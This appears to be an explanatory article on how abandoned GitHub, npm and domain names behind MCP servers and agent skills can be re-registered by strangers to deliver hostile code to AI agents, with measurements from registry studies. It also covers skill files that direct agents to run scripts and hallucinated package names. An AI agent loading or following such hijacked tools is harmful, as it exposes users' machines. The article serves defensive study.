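# Takeover of Abandoned Names in AI Tool and Plugin Registries

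## How AI tools are named and what happens when an owner leaves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often by calling outside tools. Many of these tools come from people the user has never met. The user or the agent finds a tool by name in a public catalogue, and the name points to an account on a code-sharing site, a software package or a web address. Owners often give up such names when they delete or rename an account or stop paying for a domain. On many services, a stranger can then register the old name, and software that still relies on it will fetch whatever the stranger has put there. Security researchers described this problem for web domains, email addresses and social media handles in the 2010s, and since 2025 they have been finding it in the catalogues that supply AI agents.

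### How an agent gets its tools

A language model only produces text. The application that runs it, called the host, reads that text and executes any tool call it contains. Examples of hosts include Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor. Hosts commonly connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Despite the name, many MCP servers are small programs on the user's own laptop. Others run on someone else's machine, and the host reaches them over the internet. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, the host opens a separate connection to each server and does not share the full conversation with any of them.

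In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host requests a list of tools from each connected server. The list gives each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. The host merges the lists and passes them to the model. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model picks a tool named weather_current and fills in the city. The host sends the request to the server that offered the tool and returns the answer to the model. None of the fields in the list identifies the person behind the server.

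Agents also load skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. According to the format's own guide, Agent Skills' *What are skills*, an agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup and reads the full instructions once a task matches. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) points out that those instructions can direct the agent to run scripts or call other tools with the agent's privileges. Whoever controls the text can therefore do harm without writing any code. The format dates from October 2025. Nine months later, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) counted 3.8 million skill files in 282,200 public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

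Registries are catalogues that list tools, skills, packages or models by name. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) compares skill registries to package managers and app stores. The comparison fits what users see, such as names, descriptions, download counts and a way to install. It fits less well with how the registries work, because many AI tool registries don't store the tools they list.

### One tool, several names

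Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* takes an author through publishing a small weather server, and by the end the author holds names in three places. The source code is in a GitHub repository under the author's GitHub username. The installable package is on npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages, under an npm username. The server's entry in the official MCP Registry has a name made up of the prefix "io.github.", the GitHub username and a short name for the server. If the author also runs the server online for other people, it has a web domain too. The model receives another name, that of the tool itself, such as weather_current.

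Each of these names follows different rules. An author's GitHub and npm usernames may match, but changing one does not change the other. A domain belongs to whoever keeps paying for it. The official registry checks the namespace, the part of a name that identifies the owner. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, an author must log in through GitHub or prove control of a domain, and may publish only under that account or domain. For npm packages, the registry also checks that the package contains the matching server name, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*. It makes no such check on the web address of a server that runs online, so the entry proves control of the namespace but not of that address, according to Model Context Protocol's *Remote servers*. The registry runs its checks when the author logs in and publishes, so they establish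 who held the account on that day.

Unlike the other names, a tool name has no owner who could give it up, because MCP requires it to be unique only within one server. Cursor puts the server's name in front of each tool name to tell tools apart. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that when two servers had tools of the same name, Cursor ignored the prefix and ran whichever tool came first in its list. This flaw can occur without an owner leaving.

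### Where the files sit and when software looks up the name

An index registry lists links to files kept elsewhere, while a hosting registry stores and delivers the files itself. The official MCP Registry is an index registry that holds descriptions and points to npm and similar stores for the code. The Model Context Protocol project expects other catalogues to copy the registry's entries, perhaps once an hour, and wants host applications to read those catalogues instead of the original, so one link can end up in many places. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of July 2026 authors could not delete an entry or change the details of a published version, and could only add a newer version.

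Index registries depend heavily on GitHub. In mid-2025 Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries. Four of the six were indexes, and 52,102 of their 52,539 servers (99 percent) were in public GitHub repositories. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared three skill registries and found that ClawHub stored its skills itself, while Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory linked to repositories elsewhere. Skills.sh adds a skill without any submission from its author, when somebody downloads it with the registry's command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on. The author may never learn of the entry, and so has no reason to correct it after a rename. Plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also depend on links. According to Claude Code's *Plugin marketplaces*, each catalogue entry gives a source from which to fetch the plugin, such as a git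 repository, a zip file or an npm package.

When a registry hosts the files itself, its listings don't depend on an outside account, which removes one weak point. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended hosting to the two index registries for that reason. But a hosting registry has its own account names, and its rules determine whether a stranger can claim an old one.

The timing of a name lookup matters as much as its location. Someone who copies a skill folder into a project uses the original name only once, so the copy stays the same if the original account changes hands a year later. Copying is very common. Of the skill files that Destefanis and colleagues collected, 50.5 percent duplicated another file byte for byte. But copying doesn't remove all the risk, because a copied skill can contain instructions for the agent to run commands or fetch outside resources, each of which may involve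 a new lookup of another name.

MCP servers often depend on their names for much longer. The host's settings file holds a start command for each local server and a web address for each online one. If the command requests the latest version of an npm package, the launcher npx fetches that version at every start, as Li and Gao describe. For an online server, the host uses the saved address every time it connects. The user decides once to trust the tool, and the software relies on the name from then on, perhaps for months.

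### What a takeover requires

The general pattern is older than AI agents. Gruss, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Use-After-FreeMail*, took it from programming, where a "use-after-free" bug arises when a program releases a piece of memory but keeps the address and later uses it again. By then something else may be there. In their generalisation a holder H, which can be a person, a database or a program, stores an identifier I, and the identifier leads to a resource R:

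H → I → R

The danger is a silent change to

H → I → R′

in which the holder and the identifier stay the same and only the resource differs. Gruss and colleagues give two ways to prevent it. Either nobody can attach a new resource to the old identifier, or every holder gets notice of the exchange. For AI tools, H is a registry entry or a host's settings file, I is the name, and R is the tool.

A link or name still in use after the thing it pointed to has gone or moved is a dangling reference. Most dangling references do no worse than fail. For a stranger to take over the tool behind one, four things must all hold:

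1. A reference persists: some registry entry, settings file or script still uses the name.
2. The owner has given the name up, by deleting or renaming an account or by letting a domain lapse.
3. A stranger can register the name.
4. The user's software checks nothing beyond the name before it loads what it finds.

Several parties can stop a takeover from reaching users. A registry can correct its links, and an owner can keep the old name. The service that issues names can refuse to reissue an old one, as GitHub does for some heavily used repositories. A user can fix a reference to one exact version of the files, which is called pinning, so that a substitute fails to load.

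A claimable name is one that its owner has given up and a stranger could register. Researchers can count claimable names from outside by comparing registry listings with the accounts behind them. It is harder to count the users whose software still fetches tools by those names without further checks. If a name has no such users, a stranger who registers it gains only a username.

With such users, the stranger gains what *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues) calls residual trust. This is the reputation a domain built up under its old owner, which passes to the new one without anyone deciding that it should. The paper stresses that much of the traffic to lapsed domains comes from automated programs, such as software updaters and browser plugins, whose users don't know the domain has expired. A host that fetches its MCP servers at startup is another such program.

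### A weather server changes hands

In this invented example, an author with the GitHub username "old-name" publishes a weather server. A user, Ben, sets his host to fetch the current code from the author's GitHub repository each time it starts. The server gets about thirty downloads a week. That is too few for GitHub to retire the name, since *Username reference* sets the threshold at more than 100 copies or automated uses in the week before a rename.

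| Date in 2026 | Event | What the author sees | What the index registry shows | What Ben sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The author publishes the server | A new repository under old-name | A link to old-name/weather | Nothing yet |
| 2 February | Ben reads the code and installs the server | Slightly more traffic | The same link | Correct forecasts |
| 4 May | The author renames the account to new-name | The same repository, now under new-name | The same link, which GitHub forwards to new-name/weather | Correct forecasts, from the same code |
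| 20 July | A stranger registers old-name | No change | The same link, still forwarding | Correct forecasts, from the same code |
| 23 July | The stranger creates a repository called weather | No change | The same link, which now opens the stranger's repository | At the next start, a tool still named weather_current, from the stranger's code |

The forwarding from the old address to the new one is called a redirect. GitHub's *Username changes* tells people who rename an account that the redirect stops working if the new holder of the old username creates a repository with the same name, and recommends updating existing addresses. The author can do that on their own machines, but they can't edit Ben's settings file and have probably never heard of him.

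Suppose a second user, Clara, installed the same server from npm. Nothing changes for her on 23 July, because the author still has the npm account. A third user, Dev, connects to a copy that the author runs online, and he is safe as long as the author keeps paying for the domain. All three chose the same tool from the same listing, but only Ben gets the stranger's code. He would have avoided it too if he had pinned the version he read in February.

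The official MCP Registry grants publishing rights by GitHub username, and from 20 July the username old-name belongs to the stranger. Under the documented login rule, the stranger could then publish under the namespace that the author used in January.

### Other ways a name can deceive

Several other attacks put hostile code behind a name that looks trustworthy, and they call for other defences.

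Look-alike names depend on a mistake by the user, whereas Ben typed everything correctly. Gruss and colleagues distinguish them from dangling references because the correct reference never dangles and the attacker has to wait for somebody to get it wrong. Look-alikes are easy to create around MCP because developers add "mcp" or "mcp-server" to a product's name in any order. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6 percent of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Many of these maintainers are presumably honest developers who built on the same product, but a user can't identify them from the package names alone.

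An attacker can also take over an account that its owner still uses. Li and Gao checked 5,659 examples of server settings on the registry mcp.so and found nine GitHub access tokens that people had posted by accident, five of which still worked in July 2025. Anyone with a working token could have altered the owner's server. A ban on reissuing old names doesn't prevent this, so the owner has to revoke the token.

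The original author can also make a tool malicious, or sell it to someone who will. A rug pull is any change that makes a trusted tool malicious, whoever controls it, so a takeover can end in one. When the original author makes the change, every ownership check passes, so only checks on the tool's content can protect the user.

A newer case comes from language models, which sometimes produce the names of packages that have never existed. A stranger can register such a name and wait for a model to produce it again. Unlike an abandoned name, it has no previous owner and no reputation to inherit.

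Many services let people reset a password by email. If the domain of a tool author's email address lapses, its next owner may receive the reset message and use it to take over an account the author never gave up. Gruss et al. and Lever et al. both describe this method for other kinds of account. A registry that checks only for deleted and renamed accounts would miss the takeover, because the account keeps its name.

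## What earlier studies of domains, usernames and packages found

Researchers had been counting claimable address blocks, subdomains, usernames, mailboxes and software packages for more than a decade before anyone looked for claimable names in AI tool registries. Nearly all reported how many names a stranger could have taken, but few could tell how many strangers did take, and fewer still what the new holders did with them. Where counts of both claimable and taken names exist, they are far apart, so a count of claimable AI tools also needs careful reading.

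### An expired domain as proof of identity

*The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2014) describes an early attack involving blocks of internet addresses. The company LinkTel had stopped operating and let its web domain expire, but a public database still listed it as the holder of several address blocks, with a contact email address at the expired domain. An attacker registered the domain and approached an internet provider, posing as LinkTel. The provider apparently compared the attacker's email address with the database, found a match and connected the address blocks. For several months the attacker used them to send spam and host websites advertising dubious products. When LinkTel's owner revived the business and complained, the provider at first refused to act because the owner could not disprove the attacker's claim.

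Schlamp and colleagues then searched the database of RIPE, the address registry for the European region, for other holders in the same position. In July 2014 they extracted 21,061 distinct domains from its contact details and found that 214 had expired. The holders they could link to these expired domains had 773 blocks of 256 addresses each and 54 networks. About 90 percent of these were still in use, so a takeover would have disrupted a working network and probably been noticed. They then kept only the holders with no activity for more than six months in either the database or the internet's routing records, which left 73 blocks and 7 networks.

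These figures are now out of date, and the researchers planned to telephone the holders before publishing. But the drop from 773 blocks to 73 still shows that adding one more condition can shrink a count of claimable names tenfold.

### How a DNS record comes to point at a stranger's server

LinkTel lost its domain, but more often an organisation keeps its domain and gives up a server the domain points to. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory, in which a domain's owner records where each name under it leads.

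Suppose a company rents a web server from a cloud provider for a product launch and calls it "spring-launch". The provider gives the server an address made up of that name and the provider's domain. The company adds a DNS record that sends visitors from launch.example.com to this address. A year later, it cancels the server but forgets to delete the DNS record. The provider makes the name "spring-launch" available again, and another customer takes it. Anyone who visits launch.example.com now reaches the other customer's server, even though the company still owns example.com.

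In 2016 Liu, Hao and Wang published the first large count of such records in *All Your DNS Records Point to Us*. They found 467 that a stranger could exploit, spread over 277 of the 10,000 most popular web domains and 52 university domains. Some records pointed to cloud servers, as in the example. Others pointed to an expired domain or to an outside service that the owner had stopped using, such as an online shop builder. Liu and colleagues blamed all of these on DNS not checking whether the machine a record points to still belongs to whoever wrote the record.

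Later counts vary widely. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) describe a follow-up study that found more than 700,000 domains pointing to cloud addresses that no customer held. They report that *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) tested for discontinued services at 31 providers and found 887 vulnerable domains. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) covered 89 million subdomains and found about 1,000 dangling ones at content delivery networks, which serve copies of a website from many locations.

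Each team looked at different services and had its own way of deciding that a record was dangling, so these numbers don't form a trend. One common method is to send a short test signal and treat a lack of reply as a sign that the server has gone. Frieß and colleagues found that this overstates the number of dead services by around 20 percent, because some working servers ignore the signal.

*Detecting and Measuring Security Risks of Hosting-Based Dangling Domains* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how quickly more domains become open to takeover. It covers the million most popular domains from December 2021 to July 2022. The results are summarised in *Unravelling the threat of hosting-based domain takeovers* (2024), on the blog of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Of 165 hosting services, 65 had weaknesses that could let a stranger take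 over a former customer's domain name. The researchers confirmed 10,351 vulnerable names, and more than 200 new ones appeared every week. At that rate, even if every vulnerable name had been fixed, as many new ones would have appeared within a year.

### Which abandoned cloud names attackers took

Those counts all measure opportunities for takeover. Frieß and colleagues were the first to search systematically for people who had used them. In January 2020 they began monitoring 1.5 million domain names that pointed to cloud services and belonged to companies, universities and governments, a list that doubled over three years. After a few months they noticed dead pages of unrelated organisations coming back with nearly identical "under maintenance" notices in several languages, with thousands of other pages behind each notice.

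The researchers turned shared features, such as the misspelling "Comming soon" or a sudden change of language, into signatures and searched their weekly snapshots for more hijacks. They found 20,904 hijacks on 17,698 different names. The victims included 31 percent of the Fortune 500. The researchers notified more than 300 organisations, which confirmed the abuse.

The hijacked names make up about 0.6 percent of the list. The share must have been higher among names that a stranger could have claimed, because much of the list was presumably in normal use, but Frieß and colleagues do not say how many names were claimable. They searched for the same out-of-place content on many unrelated sites, so they would have missed an attacker who rebuilt one company's old page to deceive that company's customers.

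Attackers used about 75 percent of the hijacked pages to try to raise other sites, often gambling sites, in search rankings. Earlier researchers had expected attackers to spread malware. Frieß and colleagues found some malware, along with stolen cookies and fraudulent certificates, but the typical attacker was exploiting the parent domain's reputation. Nearly all the parent domains were more than a year old, and most were more than ten years old. These findings are a poor guide to what an attacker would do with an AI tool, where the new holder of a name may be able to run code on the user's machine and has less need of search rankings.

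Many owners corrected the DNS record within 15 days, but more than a third of the hijacks lasted longer than 65 days, and some lasted over a year. The owners were large organisations, most of which presumably had staff to look after their websites.

In the study, attackers also hijacked only resources whose names customers choose freely, like "spring-launch" in the example. More than half of the hijacks were on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and 2,227 involved websites in Amazon's S3 storage service. None involved a numeric internet address. Cloud providers assign those at random from a large pool, so an attacker who wants a particular one has to keep trying, whereas a freely chosen name takes one attempt. The largest of the earlier counts, the 700,000 domains, concerned takeovers through numeric addresses, which Frieß and colleagues never saw. Account, package and repository names are all freely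 chosen, so this evidence suggests they are the kind of resource attackers prefer.

### Usernames with a second owner

Twitter identified each account by a permanent number, but people and websites referred to it by its username. When a user changed the username or deleted the account, anyone could take the old name. In *What's in a Name?*, Mariconti, Onaolapo and colleagues (2017) measured how often this happened. They collected one percent of all public tweets from October 2015 to April 2016 and found 106,935 usernames that more than one account had held. These usernames involved 196,200 accounts, or 0.27 percent of those in the sample. This is an undercount, because a reused username was counted only if at least two of its holders appeared in the sample.

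Much of this reuse may have been innocent, since two people called John Smith can want the same username. To look for abuse, the researchers checked which accounts Twitter later suspended. Twitter suspended 10 percent of the accounts whose only recorded username had belonged to someone else, compared with 5 percent of accounts chosen at random. Suspension is only rough evidence of abuse, because Twitter suspended people for many reasons, but as a group the new holders behaved worse than average.

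The results were much worse for famous names. Of 4,263 accounts with more than a million followers, 42 gave up a username that another account then took. In 20 of these cases, Twitter suspended the new holder for breaking its rules. Mariconti and colleagues did not see what the suspended accounts had posted, because none of it was in their sample. They saw no clear ill intent in nine cases, and in two the new holder ran a parody of the old one. Some owners, including Manchester City Football Club, had guarded against a takeover by opening a second account to hold the old name.

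Both this study and that of Frieß and colleagues suggest that abuse is concentrated on names with established reputations. If so, an average over all claimable names understates the danger for the few that many people rely on and overstates it for the rest.

Mariconti and colleagues also looked for leftover web links to the reused usernames. They found 20,457, which led to only 12,037 of the names, or 11 percent. Most of the links were on ordinary, popular websites, whose editors had presumably not noticed that the account had changed hands. Accounts that went through several usernames tended to pick ones with more links. One group of 48 accounts passed 187 usernames among themselves, with one account taking up each name as another dropped it.

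### Recycled mailboxes

In June 2013 Yahoo announced that it would give away email addresses that nobody had used for at least a year. It promised to wait 30 days before reissuing an address, and in that time to tell senders that the account no longer existed, unsubscribe it from commercial mailing lists and notify important contacts such as banks. Mail for the old owners kept arriving despite these precautions. BetaNews' *Yahoo gifts me the keys to someone else's life* (2013) is a first-hand account by a journalist who received a previous owner's mail at a recycled address, including details relating to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Silicon UK's *Recycled Yahoo Mail Addresses Still Receive Messages For Previous Owner* reported that other new owners were getting sensitive information and passwords.

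Yahoo had already tried one of the two remedies that Gruss and colleagues later described in general terms, notifying every holder of a name of the change. This is hard when the holders include small websites, old friends and forgotten subscriptions that the provider has no list of.

Gruss and colleagues also measured how many old email addresses a stranger could have taken. They sampled 100,000 addresses at the ten largest free email providers from leaked databases. After weighting by provider size, about a third were free to register. Some of these had probably never existed, because many websites accept an invented address at sign-up, so a stranger who registered one would not receive mail meant for a former owner.

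A study with 31 volunteers came closer to measuring real harm. Eighteen of them supplied a total of 23 email addresses they no longer used. Seventeen of the addresses were free to register, and six of those, about one in three, still led to accounts on other websites. With the owners' permission, the researchers registered the six addresses and tried to reset the passwords. They got into the Amazon accounts of half of these owners, where they could have placed orders, and could read the bank details of two. The sample was tiny and came from a university, but few studies have tested what an attacker could do with claimable names.

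Gruss and colleagues also registered the lapsed domain of a dating service to keep it from attackers. The service had owned the domain until about 2013, and leaked databases contained 83,735 email addresses at that domain. The researchers set up a mail server that refused every message. The first connection arrived in less than three minutes. Over five days, other servers tried to deliver more than a million messages to 85,690 recipients. The researchers suspected that most of the messages were spam, so the volume is a poor measure of how many people would have come to harm. The attempts do show that automated senders can keep using an address for years after it stops working.

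### Packages and repositories

Software packages are the closest precedent for AI tools, because the new holder of a package name can supply code that other people's computers run. In *Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2023) monitored six package registries for a year from January 2021, covering four million packages. They looked at abandoned accounts, deleted packages and renamed repositories.

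Package authors log in with an email address or, on some registries, a GitHub account, so a stranger who registers a lapsed email domain or a deleted GitHub username may be able to log in as the author. Gu and colleagues counted 16,807 exposed accounts, which controlled 40,327 packages. The count has errors in both directions. For PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, the researchers had to assume that an author's published contact address was also the login address. They counted some deleted GitHub names that were still within the 90 days before GitHub releases them, and they missed lapsed domains that a dealer had already bought to resell.

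Authors removed 110,096 packages from PyPI, and 85,192 of the names were still free to take. People had reused the other 24,904, and in 8,283 cases, about one in thirteen of all the deleted names, the new maintainer was a different person. On npm, 229 of 62,395 deleted names, or 0.4 percent, had passed to a different maintainer. The npm share is lower partly because npm's staff place an empty package under the name of any package they remove as malicious, which had blocked 21,787 of the names.

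These are changes of maintainer, not attacks, and many of the new maintainers presumably just wanted a good name that was free. But npm's website displayed the old package's download count on the new package's page, so the new package looked as popular as the old one from the start.

The third weakness involves redirects. In the Go programming language, authors keep packages in their own repositories instead of uploading them to a central store, and each package's name includes the author's account name. If the author renames the account, the old package name works only through GitHub's redirect. Gu and colleagues found 11,788 Go packages on GitHub with a redirect from a deleted account, about 2 percent of those they checked, and another 333 on GitLab, a similar site. They named the attack "package redirection hijacking", and Li and Gao adapted the name for MCP servers.

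Gu and colleagues obtained a month of download figures for Go packages from one company's mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages for faster access. Many downloads still came through the old addresses, including all 6,066 downloads of one package. Any of those requests could have fetched a stranger's code if someone had claimed the old account name.

Researchers can seldom test such a takeover on real packages. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) examined CocoaPods, a registry of code libraries for iPhone apps, many of which are hosted on GitHub or on their developers' own domains. It staged the attack on its own test material rather than on real libraries, because claiming an abandoned account name permanently breaks the redirect and could stop every app that depends on the library from building. The same obstacle applies wherever a redirect keeps a dangling reference working, and it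 is one reason this literature mostly counts exposures and rarely measures their consequences.

Mirrors can also continue to offer packages that have been deleted from the main registry. Gu and colleagues found 51,387 packages on one PyPI mirror that no longer existed on PyPI. Users could still install them and had no reason to think anything had changed. If a stranger published a new package under one of these names on PyPI, the mirror would replace the old files at its next update. The researchers confirmed this with harmless copies of the original packages.

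npm began enforcing a second login step in March 2022, after Gu and colleagues had collected their account data, so it is now harder for an attacker who controls an author's old email address to take over the account. PyPI added a way to mark an author's email address as no longer verified, which the researchers described as a partial fix. The figures from 2021 and 2022 therefore show how large the problem could become when it received little attention, and are unlikely to match what a stranger could take over today.

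### Ownership checked only once

Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, ties each namespace to a web domain. Anyone who proves control of example.com may publish packages under com.example, and keeps that permission even if the domain later changes hands. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026) found these leftover permissions, which they call zombies, in 15 percent of Maven Central's namespaces.

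They compared this with two other systems that rely on domain ownership. One is the certificates that let a browser confirm which website it has reached. These expire, and only 2.7 percent of those for newly created domains were zombies. The other is the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people use a web domain as the name of a cryptocurrency wallet. One of its two methods records the link permanently after a single check. Of those links, 24 percent were zombies, and nobody had ever cleared any of them. The other method looks up the domain's DNS record each time somebody uses the name, and it produces no zombies.

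Certificates, wallets and Java packages differ in too many ways for the percentages alone to prove much. The two methods of the Ethereum Name Service make a fairer comparison, because they do the same job for the same kind of user. The difference in their results comes from the timing of the check.

Maven users are at risk from both the old and the new owner of a domain. The old owner keeps the right to publish, and the new owner can gain the same right by proving control of the domain, along with the trust built up by years of earlier packages. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 214 namespaces in which someone had published after the domain was re-registered. The old owner may have been the one publishing, so these cases need investigation before they can be counted as attacks.

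To show how valuable control of an established name can be, they cite an attack on WordPress, the website-building software. Someone bought a company that made a plugin with over 20,000 active installations, then released new versions containing a backdoor. The seller had not abandoned the plugin, so this was a rug pull by purchase. A lapsed domain could let an attacker do the same on Maven without the owner's cooperation and for far less money.

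### Which remedies worked

Hardly any of these researchers measured the same service before and after it changed its rules. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from comparing services that had different rules at the time.

Frieß and colleagues found no hijacked names on Google's cloud, which assigns each customer a random subdomain, so an attacker can't request a particular one. Of the hosting services that Zhang and colleagues examined, 47 used new random labels and 70 let customers choose their own. Random labels suit server addresses that nobody has to remember, but not usernames or package names, which people need to recognise and type.

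A service that issues names can refuse to reissue old ones. In 2017 Facebook and LinkedIn let users change their usernames but did not reissue the old ones, while Twitter, Pinterest and Tumblr made them available again. Mariconti and colleagues considered a ban on reuse the best solution, and Gruss and colleagues came to the same view about email addresses. The main objection is the burden of keeping records. In 2016 Liu and colleagues thought it would be too much for a cloud provider as large as Azure to remember every name each customer had ever used. Zhang and colleagues later advised hosting services to keep such a record. The objection looks weak, since Facebook and LinkedIn were already doing this for usernames. A more serious limit is that the ban lasts only as long as the service. If an email provider closes and its domain lapses, the next owner of the domain can recreate every address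 the provider had retired.

A waiting period is a milder version of the same idea. Tumblr waited 24 hours and Yahoo 30 days. Gruss and colleagues found some sign that longer periods help. At Lycos, which closed unused mailboxes after 30 days, 77 percent of the leaked addresses were free to register, compared with 2.5 percent at Yandex, which waited two years. But Yahoo and the German provider web.de both waited one year, and their figures were 56 and 20 percent, so other factors must matter too. A delay gives owners time to change their minds, but it does little about references that last for years, such as the ones to the dating service's domain.

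Another approach is to make the reference itself expire, and certificates are the main example. Issuers can also revoke a certificate early when a domain changes hands, but Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that issuers had done this for only 4.3 percent of zombie certificates. Websites were still using more than 192,000 zombie certificates months after the domains had lapsed. The researchers concluded that shorter lifetimes protect users better than revocation, since a certificate expires even if nobody revokes it.

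A registry can also limit what comes with a reclaimed account. Authors on Cargo, the registry for the Rust programming language, log in through GitHub. Gu and colleagues found that a stranger who registers a deleted GitHub username can publish new packages under the account but cannot change the previous owner's packages.

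## How many names in AI tool registries could be claimed by a stranger

Two research teams have counted claimable names in AI tool registries. In mid-2025, Li and Gao found that about 1 percent of the MCP servers listed in four index registries depended on a GitHub account name that seemed to be free. In *Malicious Or Not*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 agent skills that depended on seven claimable repositories. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either count. Both numbers are small, but the teams measured different things, and neither could tell how many people's software still relied on the names.

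### Dead links and redirects among MCP servers

Li and Gao started from a directory of 27 MCP registries and kept five that were large, displayed all their servers and accepted submissions from the public. They added npm as a sixth. Four of the six are index registries: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP. Li and Gao did not look for abandoned accounts on the two hosting registries, npm and Smithery.

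Li and Gao first checked every link in the four indexes and found 1,379 dead ones. They assumed the owners had deleted these servers, although some owners may only have made a repository private. In 1,167 cases the GitHub account in the link still existed, so a stranger could not register its name. In the other 212 the account was gone, and they counted the name as claimable.

GitHub's redirects can keep a link working after the account named in it no longer exists, so working links needed a separate check. Li and Gao found 304 links that still worked this way.

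| Registry | Dead links, percent of listings | Dead links with a missing account | Redirects from a missing account | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75 | 111 | 98 | 209 |
| MCP Market | 3.30 | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| MCP Store | 0.18 | 5 | 155 | 160 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 2.6 | 212 | 304 | 516 |

MCP Store had hardly any dead links but half of all the redirects. It was also the largest of the four, with more than 20,000 servers, which may explain some of this. Removing broken links would have caught very few of MCP Store's claimable names, since nearly all of them were behind links that worked.

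The redirects are also more worrying, because the tool keeps working and its users have no reason to check the address. A dead link has already failed for everyone who depends on it, and some of those users will have removed or replaced the tool.

Li and Gao checked whether authors were still active after renaming their accounts by looking for a second listing of the same server under the new account. They found a second listing in 139 of the 304 cases. In those cases, the catalogue contained both the old and new listings, and both led to the author's code. If a stranger took the old account name, only the new listing would still be safe, and users would have little to tell them which to choose. These cases should have been the easiest for a registry to fix, because the author had already supplied the correct address.

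Together the two groups make 516 listings. The right total to divide by is the 52,539 listings in the four indexes, not the 67,057 servers in the whole survey, because Li and Gao checked accounts only in the indexes:

516 ÷ 52,539 = 0.98 percent

This is a share of listings. Li and Gao mention that some links led to the same repository, and a popular server may appear in several registries, so there could be far fewer than 516 separate accounts behind the total. *MCP-Eco*, a dataset of November 2026, addresses this problem by merging entries from several directories when they have the same address, and it still contains 78,302 candidate servers. Li and Gao did not publish a merged count. Duplicates don't make an abandoned account any less dangerous, though, because each extra listing is another way for users to reach it.

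Another 437 index listings pointed somewhere other than a public GitHub repository, some presumably to the author's own website. Li and Gao did not check whether any of those domains had lapsed.

### What a missing account does and doesn't prove

Li and Gao treated a name as available if GitHub had no account under it, which can overstate the danger. Some of the 212 names may still have been in GitHub's 90-day waiting period. For others, GitHub may have blocked the old combination of account and repository name because of heavy use, which Li and Gao did not test for.

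*Supply Chain Insecurity* gives an idea of how much difference the blocks make. It found that 5,056 of the 83,632 GitHub repositories behind CocoaPods libraries had an abandoned account name. It then tested the 236 redirects that led to repositories with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. A stranger could have claimed 186 of them, or 79 percent.

If the same share held for Li and Gao's 304 redirects, about 240 would have been claimable. The true share was probably higher, since GitHub blocks heavily used names and most MCP servers are much less popular than those 236 libraries. The missing test therefore matters, but it probably would not have changed the overall conclusion.

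The method can also miss servers that are in danger. In the example of Ben's weather server, the stranger registered the old username on 20 July. A researcher who checked on 21 July would have found a working link and an existing account and counted the server as safe, although the stranger could have replaced it at any moment. A check on 24 July would have given the same result, although the stranger already controlled the server by then. Li and Gao's 516 cases are names that a stranger could still claim at the time of their survey, which does not measure how many others had already been taken.

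### Skills that depend on renamed accounts

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They looked for claimable names only behind the two index registries, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory.

For listings that GitHub redirected to a new address, the researchers tested whether a newcomer could use the old account and repository names together. They did not break any redirects, and they kept the account names reserved afterwards so that nobody else could take them. Because each test took manual work, they tested only repositories with five or more stars.

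Seven repositories failed the test. Five supplied 77 skills on Skills.sh, and two supplied 44 on SkillsDirectory. Developers often keep many skills in one repository, so a stranger who took one name would have gained control of about 17 skills on average. The most popular of the seven had 159 stars.

Skills.sh also publishes download counts, which for the claimable skills had a median of 25 and a maximum of 2,032. A count that high is unusual for the registry. Of 62,219 Skills.sh skills that Holzbauer and colleagues examined in another part of the study, only 755 had more than 1,000 installations.

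The 121 skills are 0.05 percent of the 238,180 total, but that total includes ClawHub's skills and tens of thousands found only by searching GitHub. It makes more sense to calculate the share for each index registry separately. The 77 skills are 0.06 percent of the 125,928 that the researchers could download from Skills.sh, and the 44 are 0.25 percent of the 17,611 from SkillsDirectory.

The test left out two large groups, repositories with fewer than five stars and deleted repositories. In a sample of 1,431 repositories containing skills that security scanners had flagged, 43 percent had no stars, and the share was similar in a random sample of other skill repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 3,991 repositories behind Skills.sh listings no longer existed, but they do not report testing whether a stranger could recreate them. This omission could be serious, because dead links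 made up 212 of the 516 cases for MCP servers.

### Why the two results differ

Both teams counted redirects, so comparing those alone is fairest. Li and Gao found 304 redirects, or 0.58 percent of their index listings, which is nearly ten times the 0.06 percent that Holzbauer and colleagues found on Skills.sh.

Blocked names probably explain only a small part of the tenfold gap, judging by the CocoaPods result. The five-star limit must explain more, so the gap does not show that skills are ten times safer. Measuring the limit's effect would require testing the unpopular repositories.

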